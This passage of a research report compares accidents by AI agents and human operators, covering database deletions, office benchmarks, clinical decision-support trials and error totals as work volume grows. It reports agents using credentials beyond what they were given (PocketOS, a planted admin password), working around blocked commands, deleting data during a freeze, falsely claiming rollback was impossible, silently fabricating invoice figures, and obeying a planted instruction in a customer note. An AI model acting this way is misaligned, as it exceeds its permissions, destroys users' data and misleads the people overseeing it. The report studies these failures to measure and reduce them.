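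GitLab's daily backups had also been failing with an error because the backup program was too old for the database, and the mail server rejected the emails that should have warned the staff. The company recovered from a copy that an engineer had made by hand six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without that copy, it would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. Copying the data back over slow disks kept the site down for about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost roughly six hours of changes, affecting an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

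Amazon's accident came four weeks later. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an employee investigating a slow billing system meant to take a few servers offline. The employee followed an established procedure but entered one input incorrectly, which removed far more servers than intended. The command was entered at 9:37 a.m. Two core parts of the storage service S3 had to restart, and they did not recover until 1:54 p.m. Many other companies relied on S3, and King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, listed Slack and Trello among the affected services.

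| | PocketOS, 2026 | GitLab, 2017 | Amazon S3, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI agent | Engineer | Staff member |
| Trigger | Mismatched credentials, then a wrong guess about what a command would delete | Broken copying between servers, then a command on the wrong server | Slow billing system, then a wrong input |
| Permissions | A token meant for another purpose | The engineer's own access | The staff member's own access |
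| Speed | 9 seconds | Stopped after 1–2 seconds | One command |
| Backups | Volume backups lost, offsite copy survived | Regular backups had failed, one manual copy survived | Not needed |
| Downtime or missing data | Over 30 hours | About 18 hours | About 4 hours |
| Permanent loss | None reported | About 6 hours of changes | None reported |

The two human accidents probably cost more in total, but mainly because GitLab and Amazon had many more users than PocketOS. An agent with the same access at Amazon could have taken the same servers offline.

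Abdelwahab also argues that a person knows the difference between production and staging and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. The GitLab case supports only the point about asking for help. The engineer did stop and ask, but had just confused two servers whose names differed by one digit. Stopping after the mistake would not have helped PocketOS, because a single command did the damage.

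The cases differ most clearly in permissions, because the two human operators misused access their employers had given them, while the agent searched for access beyond what it had been given. Limits on each operator's permissions are therefore likely to contain a person's mistake more reliably than an agent's, unless the company also keeps spare access tokens out of the agent's reach.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents respond to outages without a person involved. He worries that an agent will one day make a complicated failure worse before anyone steps in, leaving staff to untangle both the original fault and the agent's attempted repairs. That could make agents' rare accidents more severe than people's, but it is a forecast. Human operators also make failures worse while attempting repairs, as when GitLab's engineer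 turned a slow website into an 18-hour outage.

All three companies responded by changing their systems in ways that guard against mistakes by both people and agents. Railway began delaying deletions. GitLab began copying its data every hour and made it more obvious which server an engineer was working on. Amazon limited how fast its tool could remove servers and how few it could leave running.

### An experiment on what decides the damage

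Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested how much the system matters. They point out that in the PocketOS case and two earlier ones, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback worked. In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automatic backups, and Amazon's support staff restored it a day later from an internal copy.

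In one of the experiment's two parts, a script rather than an AI model carried out 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, on four common databases. Without a backup, most of the mistakes permanently destroyed data on all four: 17 of 21 on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each maker recommends, none caused permanent loss. However, no data had changed since those backups were made, and real users would still lose any changes made after their last backup.

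In the other part, agents based on small AI models worked on nine data systems in an invented online shop. The tasks contained hazards that the instructions did not mention. In one, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and that it should free up space. In another, it was told to clean up staging, but a careless agent could run the cleanup in production. The researchers marked some production records as protected. After each trial, they checked whether the agent had destroyed or altered any of these records without good reason, and whether the system's default features could restore them.

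The table covers 432 trials per system with the four main models. "Restricted" means the agent had only the permissions needed for ordinary changes to data.

| System | Lost any protected records for good | Lost original records for good | Lost original records, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
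| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.3% | not tested |

The second column is the better measure of harm. In more than half of the trials with a permanent loss, the agent deleted a backup copy but left the originals intact. In most of those trials, the agent's instructions were to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. A human assistant who took the instructions literally would have deleted it too.

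Agents destroyed protected records about as often on Cassandra (62 trials) as on PostgreSQL (59 trials), but the severity was completely different. Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and the snapshots undid all 62 losses. PostgreSQL's default settings undid none of the losses there.

Small details of the setup also mattered. On Valkey, every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 trials with a loss, the agent tried to empty staging without first switching databases, so it emptied production. This is nearly the same mistake as the one at GitLab. Putting the production data elsewhere would have prevented these losses.

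Restricting permissions eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the command that did the damage. It barely changed the loss on PostgreSQL or MySQL, where the restricted agent could still delete rows. Some agents that were refused permission to empty a table deleted its rows instead. On four of the systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, a third to a little over half of the original-record losses came from one task. In that task, a customer note contained a planted instruction to delete orders, so those losses are due as much to the simulated attack as to the agent's carelessness.

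The experiment also included a credential comparable to the token at PocketOS, an administrator's password that the researchers had left in one of the tables. Restricted agents found it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly after the database had rejected a request.

The damage depends on both the system and the model operating it. Permanent loss ranged from 0% to about 15% between systems and from 3.0% to 16.8% between models, and the researchers could not tell which spread was truly larger. The system largely determined whether a given mistake was reversible, while the model affected how often an irreversible one happened. Models that could hardly complete ordinary tasks on Kafka or Valkey still lost data there about as often as on PostgreSQL, since emptying a database takes less knowledge than querying it properly.

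The scripted part is more informative about net accident cost. A database processes a command the same way whoever sends it, so a person typing those 22 mistakes would have lost the same data. Any difference in severity between agents' and people's accidents must therefore come from which commands each tends to choose, what access each has, and how quickly someone notices the mistake.

The experiment did not test human operators on the same tasks, so it gives no human error rate for comparison. Its agent error rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks around hazards. They used small models that run on a laptop rather than leading models, and they did not test cloud platforms, where the PocketOS accident happened. Each system had only 36 task wordings, repeated across models and runs, so the percentages are less certain than 432 trials would suggest.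 These percentages are still the best available measurements of how much default settings can change the damage from the same kind of mistake.

### Why the cases give no error rate

None of these cases comes with a figure for exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes the same gap for most uses of AI, where harms are counted but the opportunities for them are not. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting or detecting more of the failures, or companies may be using twice as many systems.

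Driving accidents can be compared per mile, which is a usable measure of exposure. Santoro gives hiring as an example of a field without such a measure. About 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. System administration also lacks a usable measure, because Railway, Amazon and their competitors don't publish how many deletions, migrations or configuration changes agents and people make.

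Counts of harm are also skewed because the press tends to report smaller accidents by agents than by humans. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports the loss of one person's teaching materials. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A professor who accidentally deleted a syllabus by hand would not make the news. Human errors are reported mainly when they are enormous, like Amazon's, or when a company publishes an unusually frank account, as GitLab did.

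This bias makes agents' accidents look more frequent relative to people's, because the press reports even small ones. It also makes the average human accident look more severe than it is, because only the worst ones become known. Anyone who estimated a human baseline from famous outages would greatly overestimate severity and greatly underestimate frequency.

In this invented example, the press reports 20 accidental deletions by agents in a year and 5 by people. It reports every agent accident, and people would otherwise have done all of the agents' jobs.

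| Assumption | Agent jobs | Human jobs | Agent deletions per million jobs | Human deletions per million jobs | Net deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure, full reporting | 10 million | 10 million | 2.0 | 0.5 | +15 |
| Agents do eight times as many jobs | 80 million | 10 million | 0.25 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Equal exposure, but the press reports one human deletion in ten | 10 million | 10 million | 2.0 | 5.0 | −30 |

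The same 25 news stories are consistent with agents being four times as dangerous as people, half as dangerous, or less than half.

The unit of exposure can also distort the result. Santoro shows that in medicine, the rate of harm changes depending on whether one divides harms by every output of an AI model, every decision in which a clinician used one, or every patient visit. For operators, one could measure accidents per command or per job. Suppose an agent and an engineer each accidentally delete something once in 10,000 jobs, but the agent uses 200 commands per job and the engineer uses 20. Per command, the agent would look ten times safer. Jobs are the better unit because a company assigns jobs and doesn't care how many commands they take.

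### How far incident databases can help

Public databases of AI incidents don't contain the missing figures for human operators. The AI Incident Database covers only harms involving AI, so it leaves out the accidents at GitLab and Amazon. Atherton and McGregor, who wrote its editorial guide, warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

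Such records are also unreliable on severity. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in another public monitor, has an AI-written summary that lists "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery, which the AI Incident Database entry does. Some agent accidents may have ended far worse than the one at PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that the deletion erased months of work and that the show could not air. Someone adding up costs from short summaries could easily rate the two accidents as equally severe.

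*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, 2026) tested whether statistical methods could make up for these gaps. It used autonomous vehicles, for which a better record exists for comparison, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The paper adapted the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring, defining six that run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated." It applied the same rules to monthly counts of incidents in the AI Incident Database and of collisions reported to California, and checked how often the two gave the same phase.

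The phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.062. Much of the mismatch arose because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to California in each of those months. Allowing for delays in news coverage did not improve the match much.

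The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per million miles fell. The decline was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the vehicles became safer, but it shows how growing use can hide an improvement.

Abraham and colleagues think that experts can do better than the statistics. They read the same incident reports and identified when the robotaxi company Cruise started and stopped operating in California, which coincided with important changes in the collision data. But this was an easy test because they already knew the industry's history. The approach would also work less well for data deletions, since no expert knows when thousands of private companies gave agents access to their databases.

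A companion paper, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), tries to estimate trends in harm and exposure separately and to state how much confidence the data allow. It rates the trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams as unclassifiable. The trend for agents' operational accidents is probably unclassifiable too, until somebody collects better data.

### What logging would settle it

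Most of the missing information passes through computers that could record it. The first missing piece is who or what issued each command. Railway's API handled the agent's command exactly as it would have handled one from a person or a script, because all three use the same kind of token. If companies gave each agent its own credentials, they could tell from their logs who or what made every change.

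The log would also have to group commands into jobs and record each job's type and whether it touched production, since agents and engineers may get different work, as they do in programming. Santoro points out that even a well-measured rate doesn't prove what caused the harm, which takes a controlled comparison. Randomly assigning similar jobs to agents and engineers would be a fairly easy way to make that comparison for routine operations.

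To log harm, the company should compare the data before and after each job instead of relying on the operator's report. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the agent gave no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where damage occurred, mostly because it ran out of allowed steps before reporting. Engineers may not report every mistake either. For each accident, the company should also record how long it took to notice the damage, how long the repair took, what it never recovered, and what customers lost.

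Railway lets users restore deleted data within 48 hours, and a restoration often means that somebody deleted the data by mistake. The share of deletions that users reverse, counted separately for agents and people, would be an easy way to estimate both error rates, and it would include small human mistakes that never reach the news. Some users will reverse a deletion only because they changed their minds, and some mistakes will go unnoticed, so a company would need to check a sample by hand.

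Few companies run enough jobs to compare agents with human operators on their own. If people accidentally delete something important once in 10,000 jobs, a company would need around 250,000 jobs from each group to have a good chance of detecting that agents do so twice as often. Hosting companies see that many jobs across their customers and could publish the rates without naming anyone.

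## How do agents' errors compare with people's in office and professional work?

In tests that gave agents and office workers the same tasks, the agents failed more often, but failure rates are a poor measure of harm. Medicine has better measurements of human error, but its trials compare clinicians with and without AI help, so they don't show how safe an AI system would be on its own.

### The same tasks for agents and people

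*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the first direct comparison of agents and people across several kinds of office work. Its 16 tasks cover data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and include matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task using any software they liked, for a total of 48 human runs. Four agents also did every task, for a total of 64 runs. They were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked the results at several points in each task.

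The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', but on tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. If a firm could spot every failure for free, it would save money by trying OpenHands with Claude first and hiring a freelancer only when the agent failed, as long as the agent succeeded on more than about one task in ten.

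Some failures were hard to spot, however. One task involved copying figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file. It didn't mention this, even in its written reasoning. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports to use instead. An accountant might well make payments based on the invented bill figures, because the spreadsheet looks finished.

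Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage fabrication by rewarding agents for producing an output, whether or not it is correct. Fabrication is hard to classify as an accident, since inventing a bill is closer to fraud than to a clerk's typing error.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are well over a year old. The baseline also wasn't purely human, since about a quarter of the human runs involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while people who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and fix its output. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, because it comes from only about three of the 48 runs.

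### What a failed benchmark task costs

Newer agents complete far more office work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare an agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best published score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

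Fable 5.2 still failed on almost 59% of the projects, but that is not an accident rate. Many of the failures in 2025 were obvious. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A client will reject a video like that and, unless the delay itself causes a loss, pay only for rework, which is part of the checking cost.

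Rejecting bad work can also be quick. The evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours, but they could compare the work with a professional's version, which a client wouldn't have.

Most of the harm comes from wrong work that the client accepts, and a pass rate doesn't measure how often that happens. Suppose a rejected market report costs $100 in rework, and an accepted report with a serious mistake costs the client $5,000.

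| | Good reports | Rejected | Accepted but wrong | Rework cost | Accident cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 59 | 1 | $5,900 | $5,000 |
| Agent B | 75 | 20 | 5 | $2,000 | $25,000 |

Agent B would do much better on a benchmark, but its accidents cost five times as much.

The Remote Labor Index also has no human error rate to subtract from the agents'. It judges agents' work against a professional's version, so people pass every project by definition. Mazeika and colleagues included only projects that a professional had completed successfully, which leaves out freelance work that clients sent back.

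### Wrong charges and refunds

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* comes closer to measuring harm because it scores how often agents break rules and how serious the violations are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains the method. In one of its two benchmarks, agents act as airline customer-service staff who talk to simulated customers, change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempts 26 tasks five times. A language model reads the full record and looks for four kinds of violation: making unauthorized changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify a customer's identity, and letting customers persuade the agent not to follow a policy.

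Of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. An agent could therefore fail some of them by doing the right thing, which is another reason not to treat failed tasks as accidents.

To score safety, the researchers multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. This resembles the formula for gross accident cost, but severity is scored from 0 to 1 instead of in dollars. The 15 agents on the tracker use models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their scores imply violations in 1% to 33% of tasks, with an average severity between 0.12 and 0.61. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks. The newest models had far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

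Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in expected harm. Two agents on the tracker completed 79% and 80% of their tasks. The first broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and the second in about 1%, with an average severity of 0.12. Expected harm, calculated by multiplying the violation rate by the average severity, was at least 15 times as high for the first agent. The exact ratio is uncertain because the second agent had so few violations and because the language model that judged them can make mistakes.

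Princeton University compared the agents only with one another, so the tracker has no human baseline. An airline could build one from its own records by counting, per 1,000 requests, the refunds its staff later corrected and the charges customers successfully disputed. It would also need to audit a random sample, since few customers complain about a refund that is too large.

Such an audit would have to cover repeated attempts at the same job. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tested agents based on open models on 40 finance tasks from the construction industry. The best agent succeeded in 67% of its attempts, but it succeeded all five times on only 38% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 14% of them (0.67 to the fifth power). The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. A finance manager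 couldn't tell from one successful run whether the agent was reliable on that task.

### Measured human error in Kenyan clinics

In medicine, researchers can have experts review a clinician's decisions and then find out how the patient fared. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. GPT-4o checks their notes in the background as they type. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for optional advice, and a red warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

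Because the clinician makes every decision, the study compares clinicians with and without an AI assistant. Its results don't measure the error rate of AI doctors.

Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Korom and colleagues published the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which are enough to calculate the approximate error rates in the main study period:

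| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

By these figures, the tool prevented five to six diagnostic errors per 100 visits. The clinicians also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed at 45% to 50% for the other group, whose warnings Penda recorded but did not display.

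The study counted any rating of 1 or 2 on a five-point scale as an error, so the high error rates don't mean that the clinics harmed half of their patients. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The physicians also saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make the care look better than it was. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyze it.

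Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the assisted clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the unassisted clinicians' patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

### Did patients do better?

A later trial at the same chain made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

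Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assisted group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the unassisted group. Before adjustment, that is about 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. But the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, assisted clinicians saw 1,088 trial patients and unassisted clinicians saw 401. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may have prevented some failures, but the range also includes no effect.

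Reviewers again rated the assisted clinicians' notes higher. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, led with this improvement. The trial found no clear effect on patients, and that result matters more for calculating accident cost.

The trial was also too small to measure rare, serious harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was too small to measure rare benefits as well. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart condition, which a specialist later confirmed, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home. A few cases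 like this could be worth more than thousands of tidier notes, but nobody knows how often they happen.

### When better notes don't mean better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who read only the notes overestimate the benefit of AI advice. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

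The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The feedback lowered that share by less than one percentage point, indistinguishable from no effect. It slightly reduced the number of plans with missing drugs but increased the number of useless tests. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also judged the plans from the written records. They thought the feedback had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 points, while the physicians who had met the same patients found a statistically insignificant reduction of about 4 points.

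This is a reason to give less weight to the improvement in Penda's notes, but not to dismiss it. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, and the academic physicians, who had more training, may have been better at judging the long-term benefit of treating them.

Abaluck and colleagues also measured severity, which few studies of AI errors do. The physicians estimated how much healthy life each patient would have lost under the health worker's plan compared with the physician's own. The average loss under the original plans was about 1,018 hours, or 42 days. The feedback reduced this loss by an estimated 147 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 840 hours to an increase of about 545.

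The human baseline in this study is worse than ordinary practice. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, and the physicians had test results the health workers hadn't seen. Comparing an autonomous AI system with these health workers would make the system look safer than it is.

### When a person and an AI catch each other's errors

A person and an AI system can be safer together than either is alone if they make different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their misses are independent, the pair would miss only 6% of hazards (20% × 30%). The assistant helps even more when the researcher is tired and notices only half of the hazards, because the share missed then falls from 50% to 15%. Radpour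 therefore objects to calling an assistant unsafe just because it scores low when tested alone.

The result depends on the misses being independent and on the researcher acting on every correct warning. With the same two success rates, the number of missed hazards can vary widely:

| Situation | Missed out of 100 hazards |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 20 |
| Independent misses, researcher acts on every correct warning | 6 |
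| Independent misses, researcher ignores 23% of correct warnings | 9 |
| Assistant misses everything that the researcher misses | 20 |
| Researcher stops looking and relies on the assistant | 30 |

In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians did not follow the advice at all in 23% of the cases.

People can also make the opposite mistake and follow bad advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. They rated how worried they were about each patient, sometimes with an AI prediction of whether the patient would need emergency attention. Compared with having no AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases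 when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading, where 100% worse means being unable to tell the two apart.

The participants easily handled the cases the algorithm found hard when they worked alone, but they began to share its errors once they saw its predictions. Multiplying miss rates measured separately would therefore have given the wrong combined miss rate.

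The overall benefit of such a tool depends on how often it misleads. If every prediction were either as good as the best in the experiment or as bad as the worst, the gains would disappear once between 31% and 41% of predictions were misleading. Real predictions mostly fall in between, and missing an emergency usually does more harm than worrying about a patient who turns out to be fine. Radpour acknowledges the danger of uncritical reliance but expects AI's false warnings to be mostly a nuisance, whereas the nursing experiment suggests that false reassurance is a bigger problem.

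Having people form their own opinion before they see the AI's should help, but it isn't enough. The Nigerian health workers wrote a full plan before getting any feedback, then followed about a third of the recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, and they reported an AI error in 0.5% of visits. People can filter out bad advice only if they know enough to recognize it, so an experienced supervisor is a better check on an agent than a trainee.

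An AI is also likely to share a person's errors when it gets all of its information from the person it is checking. If a clinician never asks about a symptom, it will be missing from the notes the AI reads. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the language model the symptoms that physicians had recorded. This improved its feedback but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The same problem would arise in an office if an agent checked a clerk's payment against the amount the clerk had typed instead of the original invoice.

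### Which occupations have a usable human baseline

Few occupations have harm rates for both people and agents doing the same work.

| Work | Human error data | Agent error data | Usable human baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Crashes and injuries per mile | Same measures, for Waymo | Yes |
| Programming | Follow-up fixes and reverts | Same measures, mostly for 2025 agents | For error rates, but not for costs |
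| Primary care | Expert ratings and patients' outcomes | Only for clinicians with AI help | For adding an assistant, but not for replacing the clinician |
| Short office tasks | Success rates in 48 runs | Success rates in 64 runs by 2025 agents | For failed tasks, but not for harm |
| Freelance projects | None, because human work is the standard | Pass rates | No |
| Airline customer service | None in Princeton's tests | Rule violations and their severity | Only if an airline measures its own staff |
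| Database and server operation | Individual accidents | Individual accidents and staged tests | No |

Primary care has the most detailed data on human errors of the office and professional jobs, but it lacks comparable data on agents because no clinic in these studies let an AI system treat patients alone. Customer service has data on agents but lacks comparable data on people. That gap would be easier to close, since an airline or bank could have its staff handle the same test requests as the agents, using their normal software, and score both by the same rules.

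## Can agents make fewer errors per task and still cause more harm in total?

Agents can make fewer errors per task and still cause more harm in total if the amount of work grows faster than the error rate falls. Suppose a clerk processes 1,000 invoices a month and makes harmful errors on 30 of them, or 3%. If an agent takes over and processes 3,000 a month with a 2% error rate, it makes 60 harmful errors. It would need an error rate of 1% to keep the total at 30.

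### Replaced work and new work

The net figure depends on where the other 2,000 invoices came from. If other clerks used to process them, people would have made 90 errors on all 3,000, and the agent has prevented 30. If they are an old backlog that nobody would have touched, there are only 30 human errors to subtract. At $50 per error for agent and clerk alike, the agent then has a net accident cost of $1,500:

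| Work | Invoices | Agent errors | Human errors avoided | Net errors | Net accident cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | −10 | −$500 |
| New | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | +40 | +$2,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 60 | 30 | +30 | +$1,500 |

Suppose agents' and people's errors cost the same. Let *h* be the human error rate, *r* the fraction by which the agent's rate is lower, and *n* the share of the agent's tasks that are new, meaning people would not otherwise have done them. Per task, the agent makes *h*(1 − *r*) errors and avoids *h*(1 − *n*) human errors, so the net change is *h*(*n* − *r*). Total errors therefore rise when *n* is greater than *r*. For example, an agent whose error rate is a third below the human rate breaks even when a third of its tasks are new.

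Few firms know how much of their agents' work is new. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks respondents what percentage of their work with Claude nobody would have done otherwise, and offers five answers, from "0-20%" to "80-100%". These bands are too wide to show whether the agent above produces a net saving or a net cost, since an answer of "20-40%" could mean either. Respondents also have to guess what would have happened without Claude.

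The accident total leaves out the benefits of new work. Each backlog invoice has an expected accident cost of $1 (2% × $50), so processing it is worthwhile if it brings in more than $1 after running costs. If the backlog contains $20,000 in unclaimed refunds, the extra $2,000 in accident costs is a poor reason to leave it unprocessed. Some new work also prevents accidents, such as searching old software for faults that nobody had time to look for.

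### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

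The error rates held steady, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within seven days of merging an AI-written pull request than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so a steady revert rate would still mean more reverts. Suppose it had 1,000 pull requests a month before the target, 20 of them reverts (an invented 2%). At the same rate, 3,100 pull requests would include 62 reverts. The estimates for individual developers suggest a lower number, about 50. As developers used more AI, their reverts rose to 1.4 times the earlier level and all their pull requests to 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

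Not all of this increase is due to AI. The company also had about 1.5 times as many active developers (3.1 ÷ 2.09), and it might have hired them anyway. He and colleagues put AI's effect on output per developer somewhere between 1.46 and 2.09 times. Dividing the 3,100 pull requests by these figures gives a rough idea of what the company would have produced without AI:

| AI's effect on output per developer | Pull requests without AI | Reverts without AI | Net reverts if the revert rate fell by a fifth | Net reverts if the rate stayed flat |
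|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 times | 1,480 | 30 | +20 | +32 |
| 1.46 times | 2,120 | 42 | +8 | +20 |

The net number of reverts is positive in every case, so the company probably had more reverts than it would have had without AI, even though each pull request was no more likely to be a revert. In return, it got more features and bug fixes. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects, which would be a benefit, or defects in new AI code.

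The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the number without human review rose about ninefold, from 110 out of 1,000 to 992 out of 3,100. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

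The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may gain less. Its developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain. They may also have used AI for safer changes. The most important limitation for accident costs is that counting reverts and quick fixes misses outages, security holes and defects that surface later. Some of those could take longer to find with less human review. The study is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out a slow one.

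### Failures per release and failures per week

Software teams often judge themselves by their change failure rate, which can fall while the number of failures rises. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) simulated two teams of eight developers, one with strong testing and frequent releases and one without. The simulated agents wrote tests, repaired failed builds, sped up releases and helped diagnose failures.

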